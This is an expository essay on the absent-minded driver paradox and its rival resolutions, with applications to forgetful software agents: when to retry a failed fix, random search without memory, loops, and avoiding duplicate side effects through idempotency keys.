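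Piccione and Rubinstein accept that these assumptions are plausible but see no reason they must hold. Aumann and colleagues had compared control over a future intersection to wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the driver in Aumann and colleagues' account also holds a strange belief, because he thinks that changing his action now is a one-off event that tells him nothing about what he will do when he faces identical circumstances again.

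Piccione and Rubinstein then restate the paradox for a computer program. The program calculates the rational plan, and the driver runs it at each intersection. After giving its answer, it lets him type Y to carry out the answer, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some probability *p*\* from now on. If the program is rational, he should presumably type Y whatever *p*\* is. But suppose its answer is 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y on any earlier occasion. Then N looks better for every *p*\* between 0 and 2/3, since V(*p*\*) is above 1.6 there. Only a program that answers 4/9 always passes this test. (Their text gives 5/9 as the probability of continuing here, but that is the probability of exiting.) They add that it is easy to invent a different test that 4/9 fails, such as asking the driver in the bar.

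### What the other replies assume

In 1997, *Games and Economic Behavior* published a set of responses to the paradox together. Piccione and Rubinstein sort these papers by whether the driver plans before he starts and how much of his later behaviour he controls.

| Position | Plan before the start? | What the driver controls at an intersection | Surviving probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
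| Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox | yes | this choice and any later one | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | yes | this choice only | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | no | this choice only, as one of two agents | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | yes | this choice, and choices in information sets that the plan would never reach | 2/3 |
| Halpern | yes | the whole plan, but only on the first visit | 2/3 |

Lipman describes the assumption in the first row as one of several approaches, and objects to the idea that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. Piccione and Rubinstein agree.

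Gilboa's two agents make the same calculation as the driver who controls one choice, so their shared plan is also to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to believe that a driver would think of himself as two selves, each equally likely to act first.

Battigalli's rule is a compromise that treats the agent at a later information set as someone who already has orders. If he was expected to act under the original plan, he will carry out those orders, because he can't observe that anyone has departed from the plan. If he was not expected to act, the earlier agent can give him new orders. Every best plan passes this test, and every plan that passes is stable but not necessarily best. Piccione and Rubinstein think the rule fits a team with poor communications, but they point out that an order can get through where information can't. An officer in the field may be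 unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember the conclusion he drew from it. The distinction matters for compaction, where a summary can drop a diagnosis and keep the instruction that followed from it.

Halpern lets the driver reconsider only on his first visit to the information set. The driver then knows that he is at the first intersection, so his calculation is the same as the one he made in the bar and gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein struggle to make sense of this. They suggest that the driver may reason that if he wants to change the plan, this must be his first chance to do so. They object that a driver who does not want to change it should also be able to infer something from that, yet he could be at the second intersection. They are more impressed by another part of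 Halpern's paper, which proposes a formal language for stating what an agent knows about the strategy it is using, since an information set leaves this out.

### Ignoring where he is

The driver could also decide without estimating where he is. At each intersection he recalls the plan he made in the bar, or works it out again as if he were still there, and follows it. He continues with probability 2/3 and earns 4/3 on average. Updateless decision theory generalizes this approach, so that an agent always follows the rule it would have chosen before making any observation.

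This has clear advantages over checking one choice at a time. That check can pass a bad plan, as it did with the two date formats, where always using the worse format was stable. It can also reject every plan, as it does in the driver's problem when he has no coin, even though always continuing is the best he can do. An updateless driver always continues and ends up at the motel.

People tend to dislike the policy because the driver has some opinion about where he is, and it seems odd that this opinion shouldn't affect his choice. A defender can reply that the opinion would be useful only if he could do different things in the two places. He can't, so he is choosing one rule for both, and the bar is the right place to judge that rule from. A person may find this hard to act on while driving, but a developer can write it into a program. If the best plan takes hours to compute, the program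 has to store it instead of recomputing it on every call.

The policy also doesn't specify what the driver should believe, and he may need a belief for other purposes. Grove and Halpern noticed that the trip seems to gain value when he reaches an intersection. In the bar, his plan is worth 4/3. At an intersection, if he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first, he values the same plan at 1.6. He would accept a payment of 4/3 to call off the trip before leaving but refuse it at the intersection, even though he was certain before he left that he would reach one. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, finds a similar jump in the value of lottery tickets.

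The jump comes from averaging over the moments at which he might be asking himself where he is. A trip that gets him home or to the motel includes two such moments, one at each intersection, while a trip that ends in the disastrous area includes only one, so the good trips count twice as much. Grove and Halpern compare this with a second method, which divides each trip's probability equally among its visits to the information set. The three endings then keep their original probabilities, the trip is worth 4/3 at every stage, and he believes with probability 2/3 instead of 3/5 that he is at the first intersection.

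### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, think the driver does learn something when he sees an exit and should change his plan because of it. They pair each of the three endings with each of two time periods, which gives six possibilities. Within each ending, both periods are equally likely. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out only the possibility that it is the second period and he has already turned off into the disastrous area.

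He updates on this in the ordinary way. If he continues with probability π, the possibility that he rules out had a probability of (1 − π)/2, so the other five add up to (1 + π)/2. Dividing by this total, he gives the motel 2π²/(1 + π), home 2π(1 − π)/(1 + π), and the disastrous area (1 − π)/(1 + π). His expected payoff is

(8π − 6π²)/(1 + π),

which is highest at π = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. There it comes to 1.67, compared with 1.6 at π = 2/3. This driver agrees that 2/3 was the right plan in the bar. He has changed his mind for a reason, as Milano and Perea see it, so there is no inconsistency, and he could not rationally have committed himself to either plan beforehand. If someone made him choose in the bar and prevented any later change, he should choose 2/3.

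Milano and Perea's answer differs from 4/9 because their driver's belief about which intersection he is at changes with each plan he considers, since a driver who continues more often is more likely to be at the second intersection. The driver who arrives at 4/9 keeps that belief fixed as he compares plans.

They support the updating with an argument about betting losses. A Dutch strategy is a series of bets that the driver accepts one by one and that together lose money however the trip ends. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3, so that in the bar he gives a probability of 2/3 to reaching home or the motel, and suppose he refuses to change this figure when he sees an exit. Their proof contains a recipe for exploiting him:

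| | Ends at home or the motel | Ends in the disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | +2 | −3.50 |
| Bet at each intersection | −1.25, twice | +3 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the stakes are in dollars, he expects to gain 1/6 of a dollar from each bet when he takes it, but he loses 50 cents on every trip. The theorem is that no betting strategy can guarantee him a loss in this way if and only if his odds on a safe ending double when he sees an exit. His initial probability of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1, so the odds must rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. With that belief he turns down the second bet.

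But the theorem is about beliefs, and it does not favour 0.53 over 2/3 as a plan. Aumann and colleagues' driver continues with probability 2/3 and believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first intersection, so his probability for a safe ending is 3/5 · 2/3 + 2/5 = 4/5. He already has the belief that the theorem requires. Getting 0.53 also requires assuming that the probability he picks now applies at both intersections. Milano and Perea assume the opposite about the bets, where their driver counts only the one in front of him on the grounds that he doesn't control the other, and it is hard to see why he should control both turnings but only one bet.

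The change lowers the driver's average payoff over many trips, from 1.33 if he keeps to a 2/3 probability of continuing to 1.28 if he switches to 0.53. The figure of 1.67 is an average over moments at an intersection, so it counts each trip that gets him home twice, once at each intersection.

Milano and Perea offer another model that avoids the conflict by changing the story. The driver may be absentminded at either exit, both or neither, and when he is absentminded at an exit he drives past without noticing it. Leaving is then the better plan if four times the probability of missing only the first exit, plus the probability of missing both, exceeds 1. When he sees an exit he learns that he has not missed both, but this does not change which plan is better, because both plans have the same result if he misses both exits. The model is consistent, but its driver differs from the original one,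 who notices each intersection as he reaches it and forgets it afterwards.

### Two pairings of belief and decision theory

The disagreements so far mix two separate questions: what the driver believes about his position and what he thinks his choice affects. Tewolde and colleagues, in their paper on computational complexity, give general definitions of two answers to each.

Under causal decision theory, an agent assumes that its choice now changes only what it does at the present decision point, and that it follows its plan at every other visit to the same information set. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its choice as evidence of what it does at every visit, so if it departs from the plan now, it assumes that it has made the same departure at any earlier visits and will make it at any later ones.

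The two rules for belief take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two wakings. Some people say that when she wakes, the probability of heads is 1/3, and others say it is 1/2.

Generalised thirding assigns each decision point *h* in an information set a probability equal to the chance of reaching *h* divided by the expected number of visits to the set. Beauty expects half a waking with heads and one waking with tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. The driver at *p* = 2/3 expects 1 + 2/3 visits, one of them at the first intersection, so the probability of being at the first intersection is again 3/5.

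Generalised double halving assigns probabilities to whole paths. If an ending's path passes through the information set, the agent divides the probability of that ending by the probability of reaching the set at all, no matter how many times the path passes through it. Beauty is sure to wake, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2. ("Double" refers to people who would still answer 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.) The driver is sure to reach an intersection, so he gives the disastrous area 1/3, home 2/9 and the motel 4/9, as he did in the bar.

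Causal decision theory is paired with thirding. For the driver, this gives the earlier calculation, in which both actions have an expected payoff of 1.6. Evidential decision theory is paired with double halving. When the driver considers continuing with probability *q*, he assumes he will do so at both intersections. He then exits at the first with probability 1 − *q*, exits at the second with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and continues past both with probability *q*². His expected payoff is 4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*², the same function as in the bar, so he again chooses 2/3 and expects 4/3.

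If the pairs are swapped, the driver moves away from the best plan:

| | Thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 2/3 | about 0.74 |
| Evidential decision theory | about 0.53 | 2/3 |

An evidential driver with thirding counts the good trips twice, once in his belief and once when he credits a single choice with its effect at both intersections. He therefore continues with probability 0.53. Milano and Perea note that Schwarz reached the same number in 2015 with the same combination. A causal driver with double halving makes the opposite mistake. If he splits each trip equally among its visits, as in Grove and Halpern's second method, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Continuing then looks worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so he continues too often.

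Drivers who use the matched pairs also avoid the betting trap. The causal driver with thirding refuses the bet at the intersection because he assigns a probability of 4/5 to a safe ending. The evidential driver with double halving still assigns it 2/3, but he expects that if he accepts the bet at one intersection, he will accept it at every intersection. He therefore calculates the loss on a safe trip as 2.50 instead of 1.25, and also refuses.

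Tewolde and colleagues restate a general result from Piccione and Rubinstein and from later work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. An agent that decides again on the way has no reason to depart from a best advance plan, whether it combines evidential decision theory with double halving or causal decision theory with thirding. Any plan that the evidential agent would keep, the causal agent would also keep, but the causal agent would keep some plans that the evidential agent would abandon. In the date format example, a causal agent that always uses the worse format expects no gain from changing one module, so it does not switch. An evidential agent assumes that changing the format in one module means changing it in both, expects the payoff to rise from 1 to 2, and switches.

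Even an evidential agent can keep a worse plan if switching to a better one requires changing its choices in two information sets at once. In the example with L, C and R, the plan "always R, then Y" earns 1. The best plan earns 5/4, but the agent can't improve on 1 by changing either part of its plan alone. So under either pair, a plan that the agent has no reason to change may not be the best one.

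The general result assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. This assumption can fail. For example, an agent might recognise its first decision as the first, but at the second be unable to rule out that it is still at the first. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the best advance plan is no longer best at the moment of choice.

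Without absentmindedness, the two decision theories recommend the same actions, and the two rules for belief give the same probabilities. A coding agent whose calls are numbered therefore never has to choose between them. When the calls are unnumbered, each theory describes something true of the agent. One call to the model can't alter the output of another, but the same model with the same context has the same probabilities of acting each time. The designer doesn't have to decide which of these facts matters more, as long as the agent's rule for belief matches its decision theory.

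### People as absentminded drivers

Testing whether people who have lost track of their own choices change their plans on the way requires making them absentminded. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics can't do this, so they tested Gilboa's version instead, with two people as the two agents. When players were repeatedly matched with new partners at random, their behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that in Huck and Müller's other treatment, where the same two people played together repeatedly, the pairs learned to take different roles, with one exiting and the other continuing.

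This is the extra equilibrium that Piccione and Rubinstein raised as an objection to Gilboa. Players with a fixed partner can reach it because they can settle into different roles over time. Deck and Sarangi add that a player who exits also risks someone else's money. People may exit less often for that reason, or because they like to leave the other player a decision.

Deck and Sarangi tried to make people forget their own choices by distracting them. They approached students at the University of Arkansas in busy places such as the student union and gave each a handheld computer. In each of 30 periods, the student had five seconds to look at a small road map with three payoffs between $1 and $5, choose "exit" or "stay", and match a letter for 10 cents. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, but never in consecutive periods. The choice at a map's first appearance applied to the first exit, and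 the choice at its second appearance applied to the second exit. To do well, students had to know whether they had seen the map before.

The 54 students then took a memory test in which they had to say which of 16 maps they had already seen. Excluding the maps from the first and last periods, they averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, compared with 7 expected from guessing. Deck and Sarangi conclude that memory was no better than chance, and one of their statistical tests supports this. The small excess over 7 is significant in another test, so the students probably remembered a little. They also mistook many new maps for ones they had seen, correctly identifying only 45 per cent as new.

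The table shows where they ended up on the maps in which memory mattered. For comparison, the last column gives the probability of exiting under the best advance plan.

| Payoffs at first exit, second exit, end | Took first exit | Took second exit | Stayed to the end | Best plan exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 65% | 14% | 22% | 33% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 77% | 12% | 12% | 25% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 69% | 15% | 17% | 75% |
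| 2, 4, 1 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 36% | 20% | 43% | 0% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 64% | 18% | 18% | 0% |

The top row is the driver's problem with a dollar added to every payoff. Nearly two thirds of the students took the first exit, the worst outcome on the map, about twice the share that would do so under the best plan. The second row is similar. If students had replanned at every turn, as in the paradox, 56 per cent would have taken the first exit on the first map and 50 per cent on the second. The actual shares were higher than these, but closer to them than to the shares under the best plan.

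After the memory test, the students saw four of the maps again, with no time limit, and chose one action that would apply at both exits. On the top map, 54 per cent now chose to stay, although they had earlier left at the first exit. On the second map, 57 per cent did the same. Deck and Sarangi interpret this as an instance of the paradox.

The students' plans and their choices on the road are hard to compare cleanly. In the planning task, students could only choose a fixed rule, so staying was the right answer on both paradox maps. On the road they chose twice and could hope to leave at the second exit, and someone following the best random plan would also have left at the first exit some of the time. The last two rows of the table are a bigger problem. On those maps a student should stay whether or not he replans on the way, and each payoff differs by only a dollar between the two maps.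 Yet 36 per cent took the first exit on one and 64 per cent on the other. On the map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, where theory predicts no paradox, only 30 per cent ended up where they later planned to go, about the same as on the paradox maps.

Students understood the task. On maps where one action was always best, they did far better than chance, and more than 40 per cent made every choice correctly on the three maps where they should always stay. They exited too often on the four maps where the end of the road paid more than the first exit, but not on the two where it paid less. We can't tell from the experiment whether they exited too often because they reasoned like the driver in the paradox or because the large payoff at the second exit attracted them.

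## When repeating an action is rational

An agent that remembers everything should sometimes retry a failed fix, because the right fix can fail by bad luck. A forgetful agent will also repeat actions without knowing it, and even its best plan includes some of these repeats. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how many.

### Trying again with a full memory

Suppose a coding agent has two candidate fixes for a bug, and exactly one is right. Fix A is right with probability 0.8 and fix B with probability 0.2. The test depends on a busy server, so the right fix passes only half the time, independently on each attempt. The wrong fix never passes.

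The agent tries A and the test fails. Either A is right but failed by chance, which had a probability of 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, or B is right, which had a probability of 0.2. A is still twice as likely as B, so the agent should try A again. After a second failure the two are equally likely, and from then on the agent should alternate. It needs 3 attempts on average. An agent that refused to try anything twice would end half its runs without a working fix.

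Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, gives the general rule for a searcher who may overlook what he is looking for. He should always look where his chance of finding it, divided by the cost of a look, is highest. For a fix with prior probability *p* and success chance *s* that has already failed *m* times, at a cost of *k* per attempt, this means choosing the highest value of

*p*(1 − *s*)^*m* · *s*/*k*.

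With equal costs, A's scores are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, and B's are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Taking them from highest to lowest gives the plan above.

The proof first rules out plans that give up on any fix for good, because they might search forever. Every plan with a finite expected search time must therefore eventually include every attempt on the list, so these plans differ only in their order. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, study searches for a single suspect passenger or container and compare neighbouring attempts. If an attempt with a lower score comes just before one with a higher score, swapping them shortens the search on average.

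The time each attempt takes can change the best order a lot. If an attempt at A takes three times as long as one at B, the agent should try A, then B, then A again. If it takes five times as long, the agent should start with B, even though A is four times as likely to be right.

The rule justifies a repeat only if the second attempt has its own chance of succeeding. If the server stays busy for an hour, trying again after a minute achieves little. If the test is fully reliable, one failure reduces a fix's score to zero, and an agent with perfect recall should never try that fix again.

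The agent doesn't need to remember much to follow this plan. The plan's order is fixed in advance and the search stops at the first success, so an agent that is still searching knows that everything so far has failed. Hoogstrate and Klaassen find that the best plan is the same whether or not the searcher remembers past inspections, as long as the searcher controls the order. A coding agent with numbered calls can also follow the plan.

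### Searching without memory

Now suppose the test is reliable, so the right fix always passes, but the agent has lost its history and its calls aren't numbered. The program rolls back every failed fix, so each call looks like the first. An agent with a full memory would try A and then, if necessary, B, for an average of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 1.2 attempts.

The forgetful agent can only choose a probability *q* of trying A, with fresh randomness at every call. If A is right, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. If B is right, it needs 1/(1 − *q*). Its expected number of attempts is

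W(*q*) = 0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*).

At the minimum, a small shift of probability towards A must save as much when A is right as it costs when B is right. This means that 0.8/*q*² = 0.2/(1 − *q*)², so *q* is twice 1 − *q*. The agent should try A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and it then needs 1.8 attempts on average. No other *q* does as well, because

W(*q*) − 1.8 = 1.8(*q* − 2/3)²/(*q*(1 − *q*)),

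which is never negative.

The same reasoning works for any number of candidates. If candidate *i* has prior *p*ᵢ and the agent tries it with probability *q*ᵢ, the expected number of attempts is Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. At the minimum, *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ² is the same for every candidate, so each *q*ᵢ is proportional to √*p*ᵢ, and the expected number of attempts is (Σ √*p*ᵢ)².

Several researchers in different fields arrived at this square-root rule. *A Simple Search Problem* (Buck and Wiedemann, 2021), written for internal use in 1984, derives it for a prize hidden in one of several boxes. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits Sundaresan with the version for someone who guesses a secret without keeping track of past guesses.

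| How the agent chooses | Probability of trying A | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory, A first | 1, then 0 | 1.2 |
| Square-root rule | 2/3 | 1.8 |
| In proportion to the priors | 0.8 | 2 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always the likelier fix | 1 | no finite average |

Choosing in proportion to the priors is no better than ignoring them. When *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, every term of the sum is 1, so the agent needs as many attempts on average as there are candidates, the same as with uniform guessing. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, raises this problem for security screening that singles out people with high prior probabilities. Press explains that even if the priors are accurate, such screening wastes effort by repeatedly checking the same innocent people.

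The waste is greater with lopsided priors. Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, considers two sites with probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent. A searcher who matches these probabilities needs two looks on average, because he needs about a hundred when the target is at the unlikely site. If he looks at the likely site 98 per cent of the time, the average drops to about 1.5. Under the square-root rule, he looks there 91 per cent of the time and the average drops to 1.2.

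Buck and Wiedemann show that when an agent uses the best random rule, forgetting multiplies its expected number of attempts by at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, where N is the number of candidates. This limit is 1.5 for two candidates, about 2.9 for ten and about 5.2 for a hundred. The worst case has priors proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. For two candidates these are 0.8 and 0.2, as in the example, which is therefore the worst case for a choice between two fixes by this measure.

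Memory saves a smaller share of attempts when the test is unreliable, because an agent with a full memory also has to repeat itself. If the right fix passes half the time, the forgetful agent needs 3.6 attempts on average, compared with 3 for the agent with a full memory. If it passes one time in ten, the forgetful agent needs 18, compared with about 16.4. When success chances differ, Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that the memoryless searcher should choose each candidate in proportion to √(*p*/*s*), where *p* is the probability that the candidate is right and *s* is the chance that it passes if it is. This favours candidates that often fail even when they are right. If fix A passes half the time when it is right, but fix B only one time in eight, the agent should try them equally often.

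### How often the best forgetful agent repeats a failed fix

With a reliable test and the square-root rule, the agent's first attempt fails in two ways:

- It tries B when A is right, with probability 1/3 · 0.8 = 4/15.
- It tries A when B is right, with probability 2/3 · 0.2 = 2/15.

Two thirds of first failures are therefore failures of B. The agent tries B again with probability 1/3 and A again with probability 2/3, so the chance that it repeats the fix that has just failed is

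2/3 · 1/3 + 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/9.

An agent with full memory would never risk repeating a failed attempt, but for an agent without memory, no other strategy would find the fix in fewer attempts on average. A log in which the second attempt repeats the first is therefore not evidence of a bad plan.

The chance that the agent repeats its last attempt rises to 1/2 after a second failure and 5/9 after a third, although its rule stays the same. This happens because the agent usually succeeds quickly when A is right, so the remaining runs are increasingly those in which B is right and the agent keeps trying A. If an investigator collects only long failed runs, even the best forgetful agent will appear to be stuck on A.

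Buck and Wiedemann prove that if the best random rule needs W attempts on average, (W − 1)/2 of them go to candidates the searcher has already ruled out. Here that is only 0.4 of the 1.8 attempts. The forgetful agent needs 0.6 more attempts on average than the agent with a full memory. Repeats account for 0.4 of that difference, and sometimes trying B first accounts for the other 0.2.

A causal agent with generalised thirding has no reason to change this rule at a call, as is true of any best advance plan. A run has 1.5 calls on average if A is right and 3 if B is right. The prior that A is right is 0.8, so at any given call the agent should believe that A is right with probability (0.8 · 1.5)/(0.8 · 1.5 + 0.2 · 3) = 2/3. If it tries A now, it expects 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4 = 2 more attempts, counting this one. If it tries B, it expects the same number, 2/3 · 2.5 + 1/3 · 1 = 2.

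### Loops and what randomness can do about them

A forgetful agent that always tries the likelier fix, A, succeeds on its first attempt in 80 per cent of its runs. In the other 20 per cent it tries A forever, because its context never changes and so it keeps making the same choice. A slight preference for A is enough to cause this. With priors of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent would loop forever in almost half its runs.

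In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) propose that learning agents that can't see the full state of their environment should use rules that randomize over actions. They study memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. Researchers had usually given such agents an internal estimate of the hidden state, but Singh and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and often relies on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states.

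The main example has two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns R in one state loses R in the other, so the agent has to alternate between the two actions to earn R at every step.

An agent that can see the state earns R at every step. An agent that always chooses the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step after that. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time breaks even on average. Payoffs further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

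| Policy | Total discounted payoff |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Alternates between the actions | at least 8 |
| Tosses a coin at each step | 0 on average |
| Always chooses the same action | at most −8 |

Singh and colleagues can make the gap between the coin and the best fixed rule as large as they like by raising R, and also the gap between seeing the state and tossing the coin. Alternating recovers most of the loss, but the agent has to know whether the current step is odd or even. They exclude alternation because it requires a memory of elapsed time, though a developer who can number the calls has no reason to exclude it.

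These are constructed examples, and memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice, according to the survey in *Learning Policies with External Memory*.

Language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their choices are. At temperature T, a model picks each option with probability proportional to *p*^(1/T), where *p* is the option's probability at temperature 1. Suppose a model chooses a fix in a single draw, and its probabilities at temperature 1 match the priors of 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 0 it always tries A and may loop forever. At temperature 0.5 it needs 4.25 attempts on average, and at 1 it needs 2. At temperature 2 it follows the square-root rule exactly. Real models choose a fix over many words, so a temperature of 2 would probably garble the rest of the output. But low temperatures, which developers often choose for reliability, are risky for an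 agent that forgets.

A forgetful agent can escape an endless loop by choosing at random, because if every candidate has some chance of being picked, it will eventually try the right one. If no candidate is right, though, it will go on forever, and it can't notice that it has already made fifty attempts. Snider suggests that a searcher who has taken more than about twice the expected number of looks can conclude that the target isn't there or that the priors are wrong. A forgetful agent can apply this rule only if the surrounding program counts its attempts.

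Some loops have causes other than forgetting. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models that write out their reasoning. They counted a response as looping if the same string of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, one small model looped in 30 per cent of its responses, although it still had access to the text it was repeating. The larger model that had served as its teacher looped in 4 per cent.

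One of their explanations resembles an information set, though. Suppose that in the training data the next useful step has a probability of 0.7 and starting over has 0.3. If the model can't tell which of five steps is the useful one, training splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each step 0.14. Starting over is then the most likely single option, so at temperature 0 the model starts over every time. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated this effect in small models trained on a path-finding task.

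Pipis and colleagues found that higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. They therefore call temperature a "stopgap" that leaves the learning errors in place. They also note that the more often a model has repeated a text, the more confident it becomes in repeating it again. In this case the record of earlier steps reinforces the loop, so giving the model more of its history could make the repetition worse.

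### Actions with side effects

So far a needless repeat has cost only time. Sending an email or paying an invoice twice does harm that the second attempt can't make up for. Suppose an agent faces two occasions that it can't tell apart, and on each it can act or do nothing. It gains *b* if it acts at least once and loses *c* if it acts twice. If it acts with probability *q* on each occasion, its expected payoff is

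U(*q*) = *b*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − *cq*² = 2*bq* − (*b* + *c*)*q*².

This is highest at *q* = *b*/(*b* + *c*), where it equals *b*²/(*b* + *c*).

An agent might make a harmless check, such as opening a configuration file to see its current value. If knowing the value is worth 10 and the time spent on a second look subtracts 0.1, the best probability of checking is 10/10.1, or about 0.99. Checking with that probability is worth 9.901 and always checking is worth 9.9, so the agent may as well always check. We should therefore expect many repeated file reads in the log of a forgetful agent that plans well.

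Now suppose the action is paying an invoice. Paying it once is worth 10, but a second payment costs 40 in fees, delays and apologies. The best probability of paying on each of the two occasions is 10/50 = 0.2. The agent then pays once in 32 per cent of runs, twice in 4 per cent and not at all in 64 per cent, for an expected payoff of 2. Always paying would earn −30. The best probability is lower when there are more occasions. With ten occasions and a cost of 40 for every extra payment, it is about 2.4 per cent, and the expected payoff is only about 1.2.

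Even the best rule for an agent that can't tell the occasions apart leaves most invoices unpaid, which would be unacceptable in practice. An agent that knows whether it has paid earns the full 10. Knowing whether it has already acted is worth *bc*/(*b* + *c*), which is 8 for the payment and about 0.1 for the file check. A designer with limited room for records should therefore use it to record payments.

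The same ratio applies to an agent that remembers trying but doesn't know whether the attempt worked. Suppose a payment request times out, and the agent thinks that it went through with probability π. A second request gains *b* if the first one failed and costs *c* if it didn't, so the agent should send it only if π is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). With the figures above, it should retry only if π is below 20 per cent.

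### Operations that are safe to repeat

Designers can often make repetition harmless by changing the operation. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the timeout to 30 seconds" is idempotent. "Raise the timeout by 25 seconds" also turns 5 seconds into 30 the first time, but an agent that forgets and repeats it ends up with 55. For an idempotent operation, *c* is close to zero, so an agent that is unsure whether it has already acted should go ahead.

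A payment isn't naturally idempotent, but the agent can make it so by sending a label called an idempotency key with its request. The service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result.

Agents without keys usually try to check before they retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) finds that this greatly reduces duplicates compared with simply retrying, which often repeats actions that have already succeeded. To test the limits of checking, Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of simulated services, such as billing and email, and compared the results with a ledger of what each service had done. The stronger models duplicated a request in 0.5 per cent of episodes when it had gone through and only the reply was lost, but in 56 per cent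 when the request was still on its way.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the second case unless the agent knows how long a request can be in transit. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that is guaranteed to finish the task when a request is lost must therefore resend it at some point. If the original was only delayed and arrives after that, both requests go through.

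Waiting helps if delays are short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got each action done exactly once in 99 per cent of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour did so in only 84 per cent. When the program attached keys and the services accepted them, the figure under the same range of delays was 94 per cent, taking an average of a minute and a half per episode.

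Being able to check can also give false confidence. In Li's sandbox, the stronger models duplicated 28 per cent of the non-idempotent actions they could check reliably, but only 13 per cent of those they couldn't check at all. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator.

Keys work only if the agent uses the same one again. Li found no duplicates in 432 cases where an agent resent a late request with its original key. In two other cases the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. Wording can also mislead a model about which key to use. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery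 key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made the right choice every time.

A forgetful agent may also have lost its original key. If it generates a random key for every call, the service processes a repeated call as a new payment, and the invoice is paid twice. If it always builds the key from the invoice number, it produces the same key both times without having to remember the first call, and the second call has no effect. The key must also be specific to the invoice, since one built from the supplier's name alone would block payment of next month's invoice.

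## When undoing earlier work is rational

An agent's context may keep a record of its actions but not its reasoning. The agent can then see that it switched a project from one library to another, but not whether it did so after a careful trial or on a hunch. If it reads something that favours the old library, it has to decide whether to switch back without knowing how good its earlier reasons were.

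### Remembering the action but not the reason

In *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, Hirshleifer and Welch (2002) model a player, either a person or a firm, that remembers its past actions but forgets the signals behind them. Over five periods, the player keeps receiving signals about which action is right, though the right action may change over time. It chooses as well as it can given what it has forgotten. In a related paper, *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness*, Welch and Hirshleifer give staff turnover as one cause of this memory loss, because a new manager knows what the firm did before but not why.

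In the working-paper version, Hirshleifer and Welch (2001) compare a forgetful player with one that has full recall. They define excess inertia as a higher probability of following old policies than full recall would produce, and excess impulsiveness as a greater readiness to follow new signals. They find that forgetting the reasons for old policies leads to excess inertia in a stable environment and can lead to excess impulsiveness in a volatile one. The forgetful player is responding optimally in both cases, so "excess" does not imply a mistake.

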